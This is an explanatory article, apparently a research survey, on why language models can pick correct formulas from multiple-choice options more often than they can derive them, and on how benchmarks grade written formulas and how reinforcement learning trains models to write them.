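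Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models a hint, the first token of an answer they had failed to produce. This recovered about 60% of the failures that reasoning could also recover, and 27% to 34% of the rest. A first token also makes guessing easier, so models may have guessed some of these answers rather than recalled them. The fill-in questions in the wireless tests gave a similar hint by showing part of the equation.

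None of these three studies tested formulas. A solver can often derive a formula, unlike the name of a book's author, so reasoning could help even when it doesn't help the solver recall the formula.

### Fitting the formula to the conditions

A correctly remembered formula can be the wrong one for the question. If a stone falls from a height comparable to the Earth's radius R, gravity gets noticeably stronger on the way down. With g as its value at the surface and no air resistance, the landing speed is

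v = √(2gh/(1 + h/R))

For a stone dropped near the ground, h/R is almost zero and this reduces to the familiar formula. If h equals R, the familiar formula gives a speed 41% too high. A solver who recalls the familiar formula immediately may not check whether g is constant.

Ran and colleagues tested for this mistake by changing one condition in an atmospheric science problem so that the standard method no longer applied, and worked out in advance the wrong answer that method would give. The weakest of nine model configurations failed the altered versions of 36% of the problems it could solve in their original form, and the strongest failed 3%. Models did worst when the change took an approximation outside its valid range, solving 42% of these problems. In the clearest case, seven of the nine configurations returned exactly the predicted wrong values.

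That agreement is good evidence that the models applied the standard method, because random slips wouldn't produce the same numbers. Ran and colleagues conclude that even leading models remain weak when conditions rule out a familiar method. This seems too strong, at least for the best configuration they tested, which had a 3% failure rate.

A list of options would help here only if it left out the wrong answer that the standard method produces. A model whose result was not on the list would then have a reason to reconsider. But the wrong answers that Ran and colleagues predicted would make excellent distractors, and a model whose wrong answer was listed might treat that as confirmation.

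Only 2 of 48 attempts succeeded on a problem about how emissions spread through the air on a totally overcast night. The problem required a set of coefficients named after Turner. GPT-5.5 with reasoning labelled its coefficients as Turner's but used another set, by Briggs. DeepSeek V4 Pro treated the air as stable because it was night, although thick cloud slows the cooling of the ground and makes the air neutral. Qwen 3.5 397B wrote the Briggs formula for sideways spread at a distance of x metres as 0.08x^0.90 instead of 0.08x/√(1 + 0.0001x). At 1,000 metres, its version gives 40 metres and the correct one gives 76. Ran and colleagues treat this problem as an illustration and leave it out of their statistics on the hardest cases.

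In harder physics problems, most errors seem to occur before the algebra. For *PhysElite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,586 problems from physics olympiad training materials and classified 100 wrong answers by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model misunderstood the physical situation in 31% of these answers, misapplied a law in 25%, and misread the geometry or the diagram in 8%. Algebra errors accounted for 18%, unfinished derivations for 13%, and numerical errors for 6%. In one example, the model took zero tension in a rope to mean that the whole system was in free fall, and missed one of the two correct solutions.

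### Carrying the algebra through

On more routine engineering problems, calculation seems to be the main difficulty. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) has 150 problem templates that generate exam-style questions and every intermediate value, or "milestone", in a reference solution. In the current version of the study, eleven models answered 15 versions of each problem.

The four models with the lowest final-answer scores, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 26B, still scored between 81% and 94%. Their wrong answers contained 46% to 59% of the milestones, while at most 17.5% would be expected by coincidence. Experts traced most wrong answers to calculation slips and found conceptual errors less often on easy problems than on harder ones. That difference probably explains much of the contrast with Claude Opus 4.6, which worked on olympiad problems.

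Milestone coverage is a rough measure of how much of a derivation is sound. A solver who takes another valid route gets no credit for the milestones that route skips, and a correct number can appear after a wrong step. But the figures show that many wrong answers come from derivations that reached a large share of the milestones. In the stone example, a solver who finds the correct time of fall and then multiplies by g incorrectly has reached the milestone before the final answer.

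Ran and colleagues describe similar failures in long calculations, where models mixed units, lost track of quantities or stopped too early. In some problems, the size of a particle depends on a correction that itself depends on the particle's size. A solver can start with a guess, calculate a new size, and repeat until the number stops changing. Models answering in prose often stopped after one round, while models writing programs could run the procedure to the end. With a list of options, the solver could skip the repetition and check which listed size fits the equation.

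Supplying the formula doesn't prevent these errors. In the clinical study, models that had both the formula and the values sometimes converted units that needed no conversion, or used the row next to the correct one in a scoring table.

### Do errors multiply with length?

If each of a derivation's n steps is correct with probability s, independently of the others, the whole derivation is correct with probability sⁿ. With s = 0.95 and n = 20, this is about 0.36, so a solver that makes mistakes on only 5% of steps would still get most 20-step derivations wrong.

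The probability that a derivation is correct is the product of each step's probability of being correct given that all earlier steps are correct. This product reduces to sⁿ only if that probability is the same at every step. In practice, some steps are harder than others, and a solver can go back and correct mistakes. If it repairs 80% of its errors without introducing new ones, the chance that a step stays wrong falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of a correct 20-step derivation rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Long chains of reasoning often include such corrections, so the error rate of first attempts at each step is a poor predictor of whether the finished derivation is correct.

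*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports results that can be compared with sⁿ. In one task, a model saw every expression in a proof and had to name the equations that justified each step, or report that none did. The 200 proofs had 3,904 steps, an average of about 19.5 each. The predictions below come from raising the accuracy per step to that power. All figures are percentages.

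| Model | Steps correct | Whole proofs predicted | Whole proofs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 82 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 67 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 55 | 70 |
| Grok 4 | 94 | 30 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 4 | 29 |

Every model did better on whole proofs than predicted. The most likely reason is that errors cluster in a few difficult proofs, which leaves more of the others entirely correct. Differences in proof length also contribute a little, since short proofs are easier to get completely right.

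Four of these five models did worse when they had to write the missing steps themselves. Arkoudas and Batzoglou removed an average of 11.7 steps from each proof and asked models to fill the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 41% of the proofs and GPT-5.2 on 61%. The simple formula would predict about 70% and 89% if these two wrote steps as accurately as they justified them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, filling 82% of the gaps, slightly more than the 79% of whole proofs it got right in the first task. Accuracy fell steeply as the gap got longer for all ten of the best models. It also fell when there were more equations to choose from.

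Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) give exact figures by length in *ProofGap*. They broke textbook solutions in mathematical analysis into single steps, which they call gaps, and asked models to prove each one in Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. A model had eight attempts at each step and passed if any of them worked. The table shows the percentage of steps proved, with 70 steps in each row.

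| Lines in the reference proof | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 3–5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 6–15 | 92.9 | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| 16 or more | 60.0 | 65.7 | 34.3 |

A constant failure rate per line doesn't fit this pattern very well. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 92.9% corresponds to proofs of about 10 lines, the same rate would give 80% at 30 lines and 60% only at about 70 lines. The last group has no upper limit on length, so it may contain some very long proofs. But longer proofs may also involve harder mathematics, and the limit of 8,192 tokens per attempt affects them most.

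Whole exercises were much harder to prove than single steps. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 both proved 87.86% of the single steps, but only 21.43% and 13.93%, respectively, of the exercises those steps came from. A model proving a single step could use results the textbook had already established, but for a whole exercise it had to find its own intermediate results, which requires planning as well as accuracy.

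An exercise has 8.66 steps on average, so sⁿ would predict about 33% for both models, which is too high. For Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a smaller model trained for formal proofs, the prediction is far too low. It proved 35.39% of the steps, which would imply about 0.01% of whole exercises, but it proved 4.28%. In the exercises it proved, it had solved only about 75% of the textbook's steps separately, so it must sometimes have found a different route, which sⁿ doesn't account for.

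These scores probably understate how well the models can derive results in ordinary notation. Xie and colleagues cite a test in which several models wrote many correct proofs in ordinary language but almost none in Lean. They also did not test any models released after July 2026.

### Missed checks

Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models write proofs containing faulty inferences that they reject when shown them in isolation. A model may not check the previous step while it is working out the next one. Free-response questions have no answer options to prompt a check, so the model has to look for mistakes unprompted.

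Detecting an error is also easier than explaining it. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 99% of the time when it judged whether equational proofs were correct, but it succeeded only 71% of the time when it also had to justify each step of a correct proof or identify and repair the first error in a faulty one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 98% to 93%. A model may therefore detect that its derivation is wrong without being able to repair it.

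Errors can also survive because later steps rely on what the model has already written. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained small models to solve equations, then inserted random operations into the models' working. In one example, they made a model add 5 to both sides, and it subtracted 5 in the next step. Models that wrote out the current equation after every operation were more accurate than models that wrote it less often. But when these models wrote a wrong equation, they tended to continue from it. Substituting the final value of x into the original equation would expose such a mistake, because this check doesn't depend on the steps in between.

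### Right answers from wrong derivations

Mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose someone believes that a dropped stone's speed v after time t is 2gt, twice the true value. They also calculate the distance fallen, h, as if the stone had moved at its final speed throughout, so h = vt. Substituting t = h/v into v = 2gt gives v² = 2gh, so v = √(2gh). This formula is right, although both of the equations it came from are wrong. The errors no longer cancel if the stone starts with a downward speed u, because the same method then gives v² = uv + 2gh instead of v² = u² + 2gh.

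A grader who looks only at the formula would give the first derivation full marks. The results for Grok 4.2 in *PhysElite* suggest that models reach correct answers through flawed steps fairly often. Grok 4.2 gave the right final answer to 33.7% of the problems but got every step right on only 21.8%, according to the models that graded it. So at least 11.9% of the problems, about a third of those answered correctly, had a flawed step. The scores for the separate subjects imply an overall accuracy of 31.6%, which would lower that share to about 31%. Some of these flaws may be minor, because a step that earned half marks also counts as flawed.

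Gull and colleagues found arithmetic errors in the written work for correct answers to engineering problems. Their software rechecked the calculations that models displayed and flagged at least one in 23.2% of Qwen3-235B's correct answers, 14.3% of Claude Sonnet 5's and 0.6% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's. Experts confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they ruled on. Qwen3-235B also displayed about three times as many calculations as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, so it had more chances to make an error. Some models do most of their reasoning in separate text that the software didn't check, so an error in the displayed version may not have affected the answer.

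Wrong principles are harder to detect than wrong arithmetic. Gull and colleagues planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. Their automatic checks caught none, and each of the four models they used as judges labelled at most about a third as errors. The true share of correct answers with flawed derivations could therefore be well above the flagged share.

Marking individual steps can also make a model look better than marking its answers. All 18 models in *PhysElite* scored higher on average for their steps than for their final answers. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 49.6% for steps and 28.1% for answers, because a derivation that ends in a wrong formula can still contain many correct steps. Measuring whether a model can derive a formula requires the share of derivations with no faulty step, which can be lower than the share of correct formulas. In the original wireless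 test, GPT-4o graded only the final expression, so DeepSeek-R1 may have derived fewer than the 9 equations it wrote correctly.

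## How written formulas are graded, and what grading adds to the gap

A correct derivation can be marked wrong because the grader fails to match its last line to the expected formula. Multiple choice largely avoids this problem, since software only has to compare two letters. Grading errors therefore mostly affect the free-response score. Rejecting correct formulas lowers that score and makes the gap between the two formats look wider than it is, while accepting wrong formulas makes the gap look narrower.

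### Why a correct answer can look wrong

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, use an undergraduate problem as an example. A photon of energy E hits an electron at rest and leaves at an angle θ, and the solver has to find its new angular frequency ω. With m for the electron's mass, c for the speed of light and ħ for the reduced Planck constant, the answer is

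ω = 1/(ħ/E + ħ(1 − cos θ)/(mc²))

Multiplying the top and bottom by Emc² gives another correct answer:

ω = Emc²/(ħ(mc² + E(1 − cos θ)))

The two always have the same value, but they look different as text. A solver could also replace 1 − cos θ with 2 sin²(θ/2), or leave out ħ and c by choosing units in which both equal 1, as physicists often do. That last version is correct only if the question allows such units.

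Other questions have several correct answers that use different variables. "Which formula gives the speed at which a dropped stone lands?" has at least three: √(2gh), gt and 2h/t, where t is the duration of the fall. If the options are √(2gh), √(gh), 2gh and gh, they show that the answer should contain only g and h. Without the options, a model can reasonably write gt, and a grader whose only reference is √(2gh) will probably reject it. This counts as an error by the model, although the question is at fault for not specifying the variables.

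Testers use five main methods to grade written formulas:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| String match | Response and reference, as text | Same or different | Rejects correct formulas |
| Symbolic check | Response and reference, as algebra | Equivalent, not equivalent or no verdict | Mostly rejects correct formulas |
| Model as judge | Question and response | Correct or incorrect | Mostly accepts wrong formulas |
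| Answer matching | Question, response and reference | Match or no match | Either kind |
| Executed code | Response and reference as programs, with test inputs | Same numbers or different | Accepts formulas that differ only outside the tests, rejects coding slips |

The last column gives only tendencies. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type.

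### Comparing text and comparing algebra

String matching accepts a response only if its text is identical to the reference, sometimes after software removes spaces and other trivial differences. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepted a response if either text contained the other, wrongly rejected 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones. The study used open-ended questions rather than formulas, which can be written in even more ways.

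A symbolic checker turns both formulas into structured expressions and tests whether they are equivalent, for example by checking that their difference simplifies to zero. This should work for the two photon formulas if the checker can parse them, but parsing is often the harder part. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

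Two of the four graders were the same program, math-verify, with different settings. One accepted 79.9% of the rewrites and the other 53.8%, and they disagreed on 49.9%. With the default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, so a full stop after a correct formula could be enough to get it rejected.

A simple string normaliser, which cleans up the text before comparing it, scored highest at 95.2%. More than half of the rewrites differed only in spaces and punctuation, which suited this method. It rejected 35.1% of rewrites involving square roots, while math-verify with its default setting rejected 0.2%. Xin points out that real models don't produce these rewrites equally often, so the percentages aren't error rates for any actual test.

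The remaining checker wrongly accepted some numbers because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on models' written answers to mathematics problems. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average. They rejected correct answers more often when they came from stronger models, partly because those models solved problems with more complicated answers. Such a checker could therefore exaggerate the format gap more for a strong model than for a weak one.

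*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. This figure is much higher than the 14%, but the two don't conflict, because it is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the correct ones. The most common causes were ordinary words included in only the model's answer or only the reference answer, and differences in formatting or notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

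### Asking a model to grade

A model can grade a response without a reference answer, using only the question. Doing this reliably requires knowledge of the physics, and the model may make the same mistake that led to the wrong answer. When Chandak and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini as judges, more than 80% of the judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Adding more judges has limited benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading judges were worth about as much as two independent votes.

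In answer matching, the grading model receives the reference answer along with the response and only has to decide whether the two agree. Chandak and colleagues told their matchers to accept a response if it contained at least as much information as the reference, in any wording, and to allow an error of up to 1% in numerical answers. Since the grading model doesn't have to solve the problem itself, even a small one may be able to do the comparison.

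Grading still produces errors in both directions. If the reference is wrong or is only one of several correct answers, even a perfect matcher will reject correct responses. A lenient grader may accept responses that are only partly right. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found o3 the most permissive of the graders it compared, and describes o3 giving credit for an incomplete set of solutions. Similar leniency may also have helped the half-billion-parameter model that nearly matched GPT-4o in the second wireless test.

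Model graders nevertheless seem to have a clear advantage where answers take many forms. In *General-Reasoner* (2025), a rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of the answers that a Gemini model had judged correct, while a model trained for grading accepted 78.7%. The advantage was particularly large in physics and engineering. Gemini's judgements weren't always right, but its errors are unlikely to explain most of the difference.

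### Running the formula as a program

Chung and colleagues ask the model for a short Python function that takes E, m, θ, c and ħ and returns ω. They run it and the reference function on the same inputs and compare the numbers rather than the formulas. Both photon formulas pass, as does the version with sin²(θ/2). The function has to accept ħ and c, which also settles the question of units.

This method can accept a wrong formula if the test inputs don't expose the difference. For example, the previous section gave √(2gh/(1 + h/R)) as the speed of a stone that falls from a great height. If all the test heights are below 100 metres, the simpler √(2gh) will agree with it to within 0.001% and will probably pass. Programming tests have had the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which using 80 times as many test cases lowered measured success by up to 28.9%.

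A program can also fail because of a coding error even when its formula is correct. To reduce this risk, *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), which presents a set of research-level physics problems, has models solve each problem in ordinary notation before copying the answer into a code template. Its graders use symbolic checks for simpler formulas and run test cases when a formula has too many equivalent forms.

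Some answers don't fit into a function that returns numbers. Chung and colleagues exclude problems whose final answer contains tensors, derivatives or integrals. A tensor equation, for instance, can be written in many forms because of its symmetries.

They also had GPT-4o grade whole solutions from A to D against an expert's solution. About a fifth of the solutions it gave an A failed the code check. On research-level problems, it gave an A to 36 of 55 attempts by o3-mini, but only about 15% of o3-mini's answers passed the code check. The letter grades gave credit for good reasoning as well as for the answer, and some of the failures may have been coding slips, but an A was supposed to mean few or no errors. The same model's free-response score could therefore be 15% or 65%, depending on the grader.

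### Comparing graders with people

The simplest way to measure a grader is to count how often it agrees with a trusted one, but this can mislead. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly, a grader that accepts everything will be right 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore use Scott's π, which subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. Let P be the share of responses on which two graders agree, and m the average of the shares they mark correct. Then

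π = (P − C)/(1 − C), where C = m² + (1 − m)²

For the grader that accepts everything, m is the average of 0.70 and 1, which is 0.85. C is then 0.745 and π is about −0.18, slightly worse than chance.

On the hardest MATH problems, they compared several ways of scoring Qwen2.5-7B with its graded free responses. The first two values are the ones given earlier:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
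| Judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, answer matching | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3, answer matching | 0.98 |

DeepSeek V3 appears twice, and giving it the reference raised π from 0.72 to 0.98. With the reference, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, about 1/400 the size, did nearly as well. The trusted grader here was math-verify, not a person, so the last two rows show that matchers agree with software on short mathematical answers. The 0.26 mostly reflects the format gap rather than bad grading of the letters, because in 85% of the disagreements the model picked the right option but couldn't write the answer.

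Two of the researchers graded four models' written answers by hand for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a collection of difficult science questions. The best matchers agreed with the two graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Multiple-choice grading and judges without a reference agreed with them much less. The human graders, like the matchers, compared responses with the reference, so these results show that matchers can grade against a reference about as well as people can, but they don't show that the references are correct.

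The comparison covers only questions that make sense without options. A model filtered about 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions down to 5,500. The researchers sampled 800 of these and kept the 493 that both considered specific enough and limited to one correct answer. By the same standard, they kept 126 of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. The filtering removed many questions in law, psychology and history, while questions with numerical answers were more likely to remain.

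Even on the questions that remained, removing the options lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points. The best models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored about 60% without the options. For those models, blind guessing explains only about 10 points of the drop.

The rankings changed too. WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell sharply on GPQA-Diamond, as did Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs on MMLU-Pro. Smaller commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. Changing the matcher caused only small, statistically insignificant changes in rank, so the choice of matcher is unlikely to explain these shifts.

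### Principia VerifyBench

Most MATH answers are short. Aggarwal and colleagues built Principia VerifyBench to compare graders on longer answers, such as equations and matrices. They collected responses from two open-weight OpenAI models and selected 100 that only math-verify judged to match the reference answer and 100 that only o3 did. Two people then judged each response, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both agreed. o3 was right in 158 of these (94.05%) and math-verify in the other 10.

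Some of math-verify's mistakes came from trivial differences in notation. It treated −4ni and −4in as different, apparently because of how one answer formatted the imaginary unit. It also rejected a correct infinite product that used m instead of n as its counting variable.

But math-verify must have accepted many wrong answers as well. People judged 93 of the 168 responses not equivalent to the reference, and math-verify was right in only 10 cases altogether, so it must have accepted at least 83 of the 93. It may therefore make errors on complicated formulas that were rare on the simpler answers in Huang and colleagues' tests. The sample can't show how common these errors are, because the researchers chose equal numbers of each kind of disagreement. It also includes only cases where the two graders disagreed, so 94.05% isn't o3's overall accuracy, and the test doesn't cover cases where both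 made the same mistake.

### Correcting a score for grader errors

If testers know how often a grader errs, they can correct the score. Let F be the true free-response accuracy, r the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured score M is then

M = rF + w(1 − F)

Solving for F gives

F = (M − w)/(r − w)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, with r and w estimated from a sample that people have also graded. In the paper's example, a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so it overestimates a model's accuracy when the true value is below 75% and underestimates it when the true value is above 75%. This grader would make the format gap look too narrow for weak models and too wide for strong ones.

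The correction works badly for poor graders. When r and w are close together, the formula divides by a number near zero, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in F. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning.

### Splitting the gap into its parts

A tester who has both scores can combine these corrections with the ones for guessing and option cues. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. It picks the right option on 80% of them, and the grader accepts 40% of its written answers, so the gap is 40 points.

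1. Remove ill-posed questions. Reviewers look for questions that need their options, have several correct answers or have a wrong key, without knowing how the model did on them. They remove 200. On the other 800, the model picks 80% correctly and the grader accepts 46% of the written answers. The gap is now 34 points, so ill-posed questions contributed 6.
2. Correct for grading error. A hand-graded sample shows that the grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. The true free-response accuracy is (0.46 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) = 0.50. The gap falls to 30 points, so grading error contributed 4.
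3. Subtract blind guessing. The scores are now 80% and 50%, as in the first section's example, so guessing contributed 12.5 points. That leaves 17.5.
4. Measure option cues. The tester replaces the distractors with ones that lack cues such as wrong units. The model's multiple-choice score falls to 73%, so cues contributed 7 points.
5. The remaining 10.5 points are questions on which the model can tell the correct formula from good distractors but can't produce it.

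The order of these corrections matters because the allowance for guessing depends on the true free-response accuracy. Using the uncorrected 40% would have made that allowance 15 points instead of 12.5.

All 30 points that remain after the second step reflect a real inability to write the answer. The later steps only divide them according to how the model managed to pick the right option anyway. The model also failed in both formats on another 20% of the questions, which don't appear in the gap. The corrected free-response score, not the gap, therefore shows how much a model can't produce.

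Some of these parts would be uncertain in practice. If people graded 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate r and w, the 4 points for grading error would have a margin of error of nearly 4 points. The 7 points for cues would include some partial knowledge, such as knowing the units. The calculation also assumes that the model always picks an answer it can write. If it sometimes doesn't, the multiple-choice score is too low and the calculation underestimates the last part.

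Studies have measured several parts of the gap, but often on different models and questions. Raman and colleagues estimated the effects of guessing and, less directly, of option cues. Huang, Aggarwal and Chandak, each with colleagues, measured grading errors.

The atmospheric tests allow a partial breakdown of the gap for one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. About 16 of its 32.6 points disappeared when the questions that failed Ran and colleagues' audit were removed, and blind guessing accounts for another 5. The remaining 12 or so come from option cues, coding slips, and problems on which the model could recognise the answer but not produce it.

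## Training models to write formulas rather than choose them

A grader that can check written formulas can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers have mostly used questions whose answer is a number, a letter or a short expression, because those are easiest to check. Two recent projects trained models to write whole formulas instead, and one of them compared this with training on multiple-choice questions.

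### Eight answers at a time

In September 2025, Li and colleagues used the training questions from their second wireless test to produce WirelessMathLM, a family of three small models. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, repeats four steps:

1. The model samples eight answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward.
3. The program compares each reward with the mean and spread of the eight.
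4. An update to the model's parameters makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The reward is

r = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × accuracy

Format is 1 if the model puts its final answer in a box, and 0 otherwise. Accuracy is 1 if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. For multiple choice, the program compares letters. For written answers, it strips out spaces and typesetting commands and checks whether the expressions are equivalent. Each answer's score in the third step is then

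A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation)

Suppose the question asks for the landing speed of the dropped stone. The model boxes all eight answers, but only one of them is √(2gh). That answer earns 1 and each of the others earns 0.1, so the mean is 0.2125 and the standard deviation is about 0.298. The correct answer scores about 2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If four of the eight were correct, the scores would be 1 and −1, so a correct answer has more influence when it is rare. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

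This suits a model that gives the correct formula a low probability but still ranks it above the distractors. With a probability of 0.08, as in the earlier example, the formula will appear in about 49% of groups of eight, and training can make it more likely each time. A formula with a probability of one in a million would almost never appear, so training would have almost nothing to reinforce.

To keep the updates small, the procedure gives no extra credit for moving an answer's probability more than 20% from its previous value in one update, and it penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting point.

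This reward does not depend on the derivation. The faulty derivation in an earlier section, in which two errors cancelled to give √(2gh), would receive the full reward, and training would make it more likely.

### WirelessMathLM's results

Li and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage correct before and after reinforcement learning.

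| Parameters | Multiple choice | Partial equation | Full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 44.36 → 53.38 | 14.29 → 36.97 | 25.13 → 36.13 |
| 3 billion | 26.32 → 48.87 | 7.14 → 17.02 | 15.71 → 28.80 |
| 0.5 billion | 27.07 → 30.08 | 5.25 → 6.09 | 24.08 → 26.18 |

The largest model improved most on partly hidden equations, where it answered 108 more of the 476 questions correctly. It also got 21 more of the 191 full equations and 12 more of the 133 multiple-choice questions right. The gap between its multiple-choice and full-equation scores narrowed only slightly, from 19.2 to 17.3 points. Given the full-equation scores, the know-or-guess model predicts gaps of 18.7 points before training and 16.0 after, so blind guessing would account for nearly all of the gap both times. This comparison is rough because, as with the other results on this test, the two formats cover different equations.

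Some of the improvement may have come from learning how to answer rather than learning mathematics. A base model may write too much or leave its answer unboxed, and the reward discourages both. Alibaba's instruction-following version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.85% on partial equations, so general training would have provided about a third of the gain on those. But it scored only 26.18% on full equations, barely more than the base model. The smallest model gained only 4 full equations from the wireless training, which also suggests that tidier answers can't explain the 21 that the largest model gained.

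The training questions may have been too similar to the test questions. The whole collection has about four questions per paper, and Li and colleagues describe splitting it into training and test sets by question rather than by paper. A model could have filled in part of an equation during training and then been tested on the same equation, fully hidden. Li and colleagues also ran the test every five training steps. If they used those results to choose which version of a model to keep, its final score would be slightly too high.

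The 7-billion-parameter model also improved on five general mathematics tests that were not part of its training, from an average of 24.8% to 33.2%. On MATH 500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 52% to 67%. Li and colleagues conclude that training on wireless problems strengthened the model's general reasoning. It may have, but the scores would also rise if the model had become better at giving its answers. They also report that 99.1% of its responses showed clear step-by-step reasoning, with connectives such as "therefore" and "hence". This is weak evidence, because a faulty derivation can contain just as many connectives.

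WirelessMathLM can't settle whether practice at writing formulas helps a model choose them, since 551 of its 3,227 training questions were multiple-choice.

### A quarter of a million formula problems

The Principia Collection, which Aggarwal and colleagues released with PrincipiaBench in March 2026, gives a cleaner test. It contains 248,748 graduate-level problems, none of them multiple-choice, with the same answer types as PrincipiaBench.

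OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote the problems from 9,573 topics in standard classifications of mathematics and physics. For each topic, it suggested 40 skills that the topic might require, then wrote a problem for each skill. A revision step made simple problems harder. For example, one draft asked which of two systems of particles has the lower free energy, and the revised version asked for upper and lower bounds on the difference. GPT-OSS-120B then attempted each problem eight times. The team kept a problem only if at least five of the answers were equivalent, and used that answer as the reference. Some reference answers are probably wrong, because a model can make the same mistake five times.

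The table shows the results of training four models on the collection. The last column gives the corrected gap on the SuperGPQA formula questions, in percentage points. Aggarwal and colleagues don't calculate this gap.

| Model | PrincipiaBench | GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | Corrected gap on SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 12.75 → 22.87 | 27.40 → 39.71 | −2.2 → 3.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Long-Base | 3.75 → 19.05 | 11.74 → 33.62 | −7.6 → 6.1 |
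| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11.31 → 29.66 | 18.09 → 43.56 | −0.6 → 5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 41.23 → 48.45 | 53.70 → 57.48 | 12.5 → 12.8 |

After being trained only to write formulas, all four models improved at that task by 7 to 18 points. They also got better at choosing answers on GPQA-Diamond, where the three base models gained 12 to 25 points and the reasoning model gained less than 4. The paper's summary gives only the base models' range.

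Two of the base models started well below the 25% that random guessing would score on four-option questions, so they must often have failed to give a usable letter. If gains are measured from 25% instead of from the models' starting scores, OctoThinker's falls from 22 points to 9 and Qwen3-4B-Base's from 25 points to 19.

Training on formulas didn't close the gap between the two formats either. In the base models, the corrected gap went from slightly negative to between 4 and 6 points, because their multiple-choice scores rose by more than blind guessing would explain. In the reasoning model, the gap barely changed. This fits the pattern in the option-removal experiments, where moderately capable models tended to gain most from options. A very weak model that improves may therefore show a wider gap for a while, even though it can write more formulas than before.

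The grader that supplies the rewards mattered as much as the problems. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same collection with each of three graders. The model reached 29.66% on PrincipiaBench when GPT-OSS-120B checked the answers, but only 14.89% with the rule-based checker math-verify. With the small grading model from *General-Reasoner*, it ended at 8.34%, below where it started. On Principia VerifyBench, about 17% of the answers this small grader accepted were wrong, compared with 3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Such errors do more damage in training than in a test, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to give more like it.

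### From writing to choosing, and back

Learning to write answers should help a model choose them, since a model that can work out an answer can usually find it on a list. The Principia results support this, but they don't show that training on formulas helps more than training on other kinds of answers. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 46.14% on GPQA-Diamond after training on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems with mostly numerical answers, and 43.56% after training on formulas.

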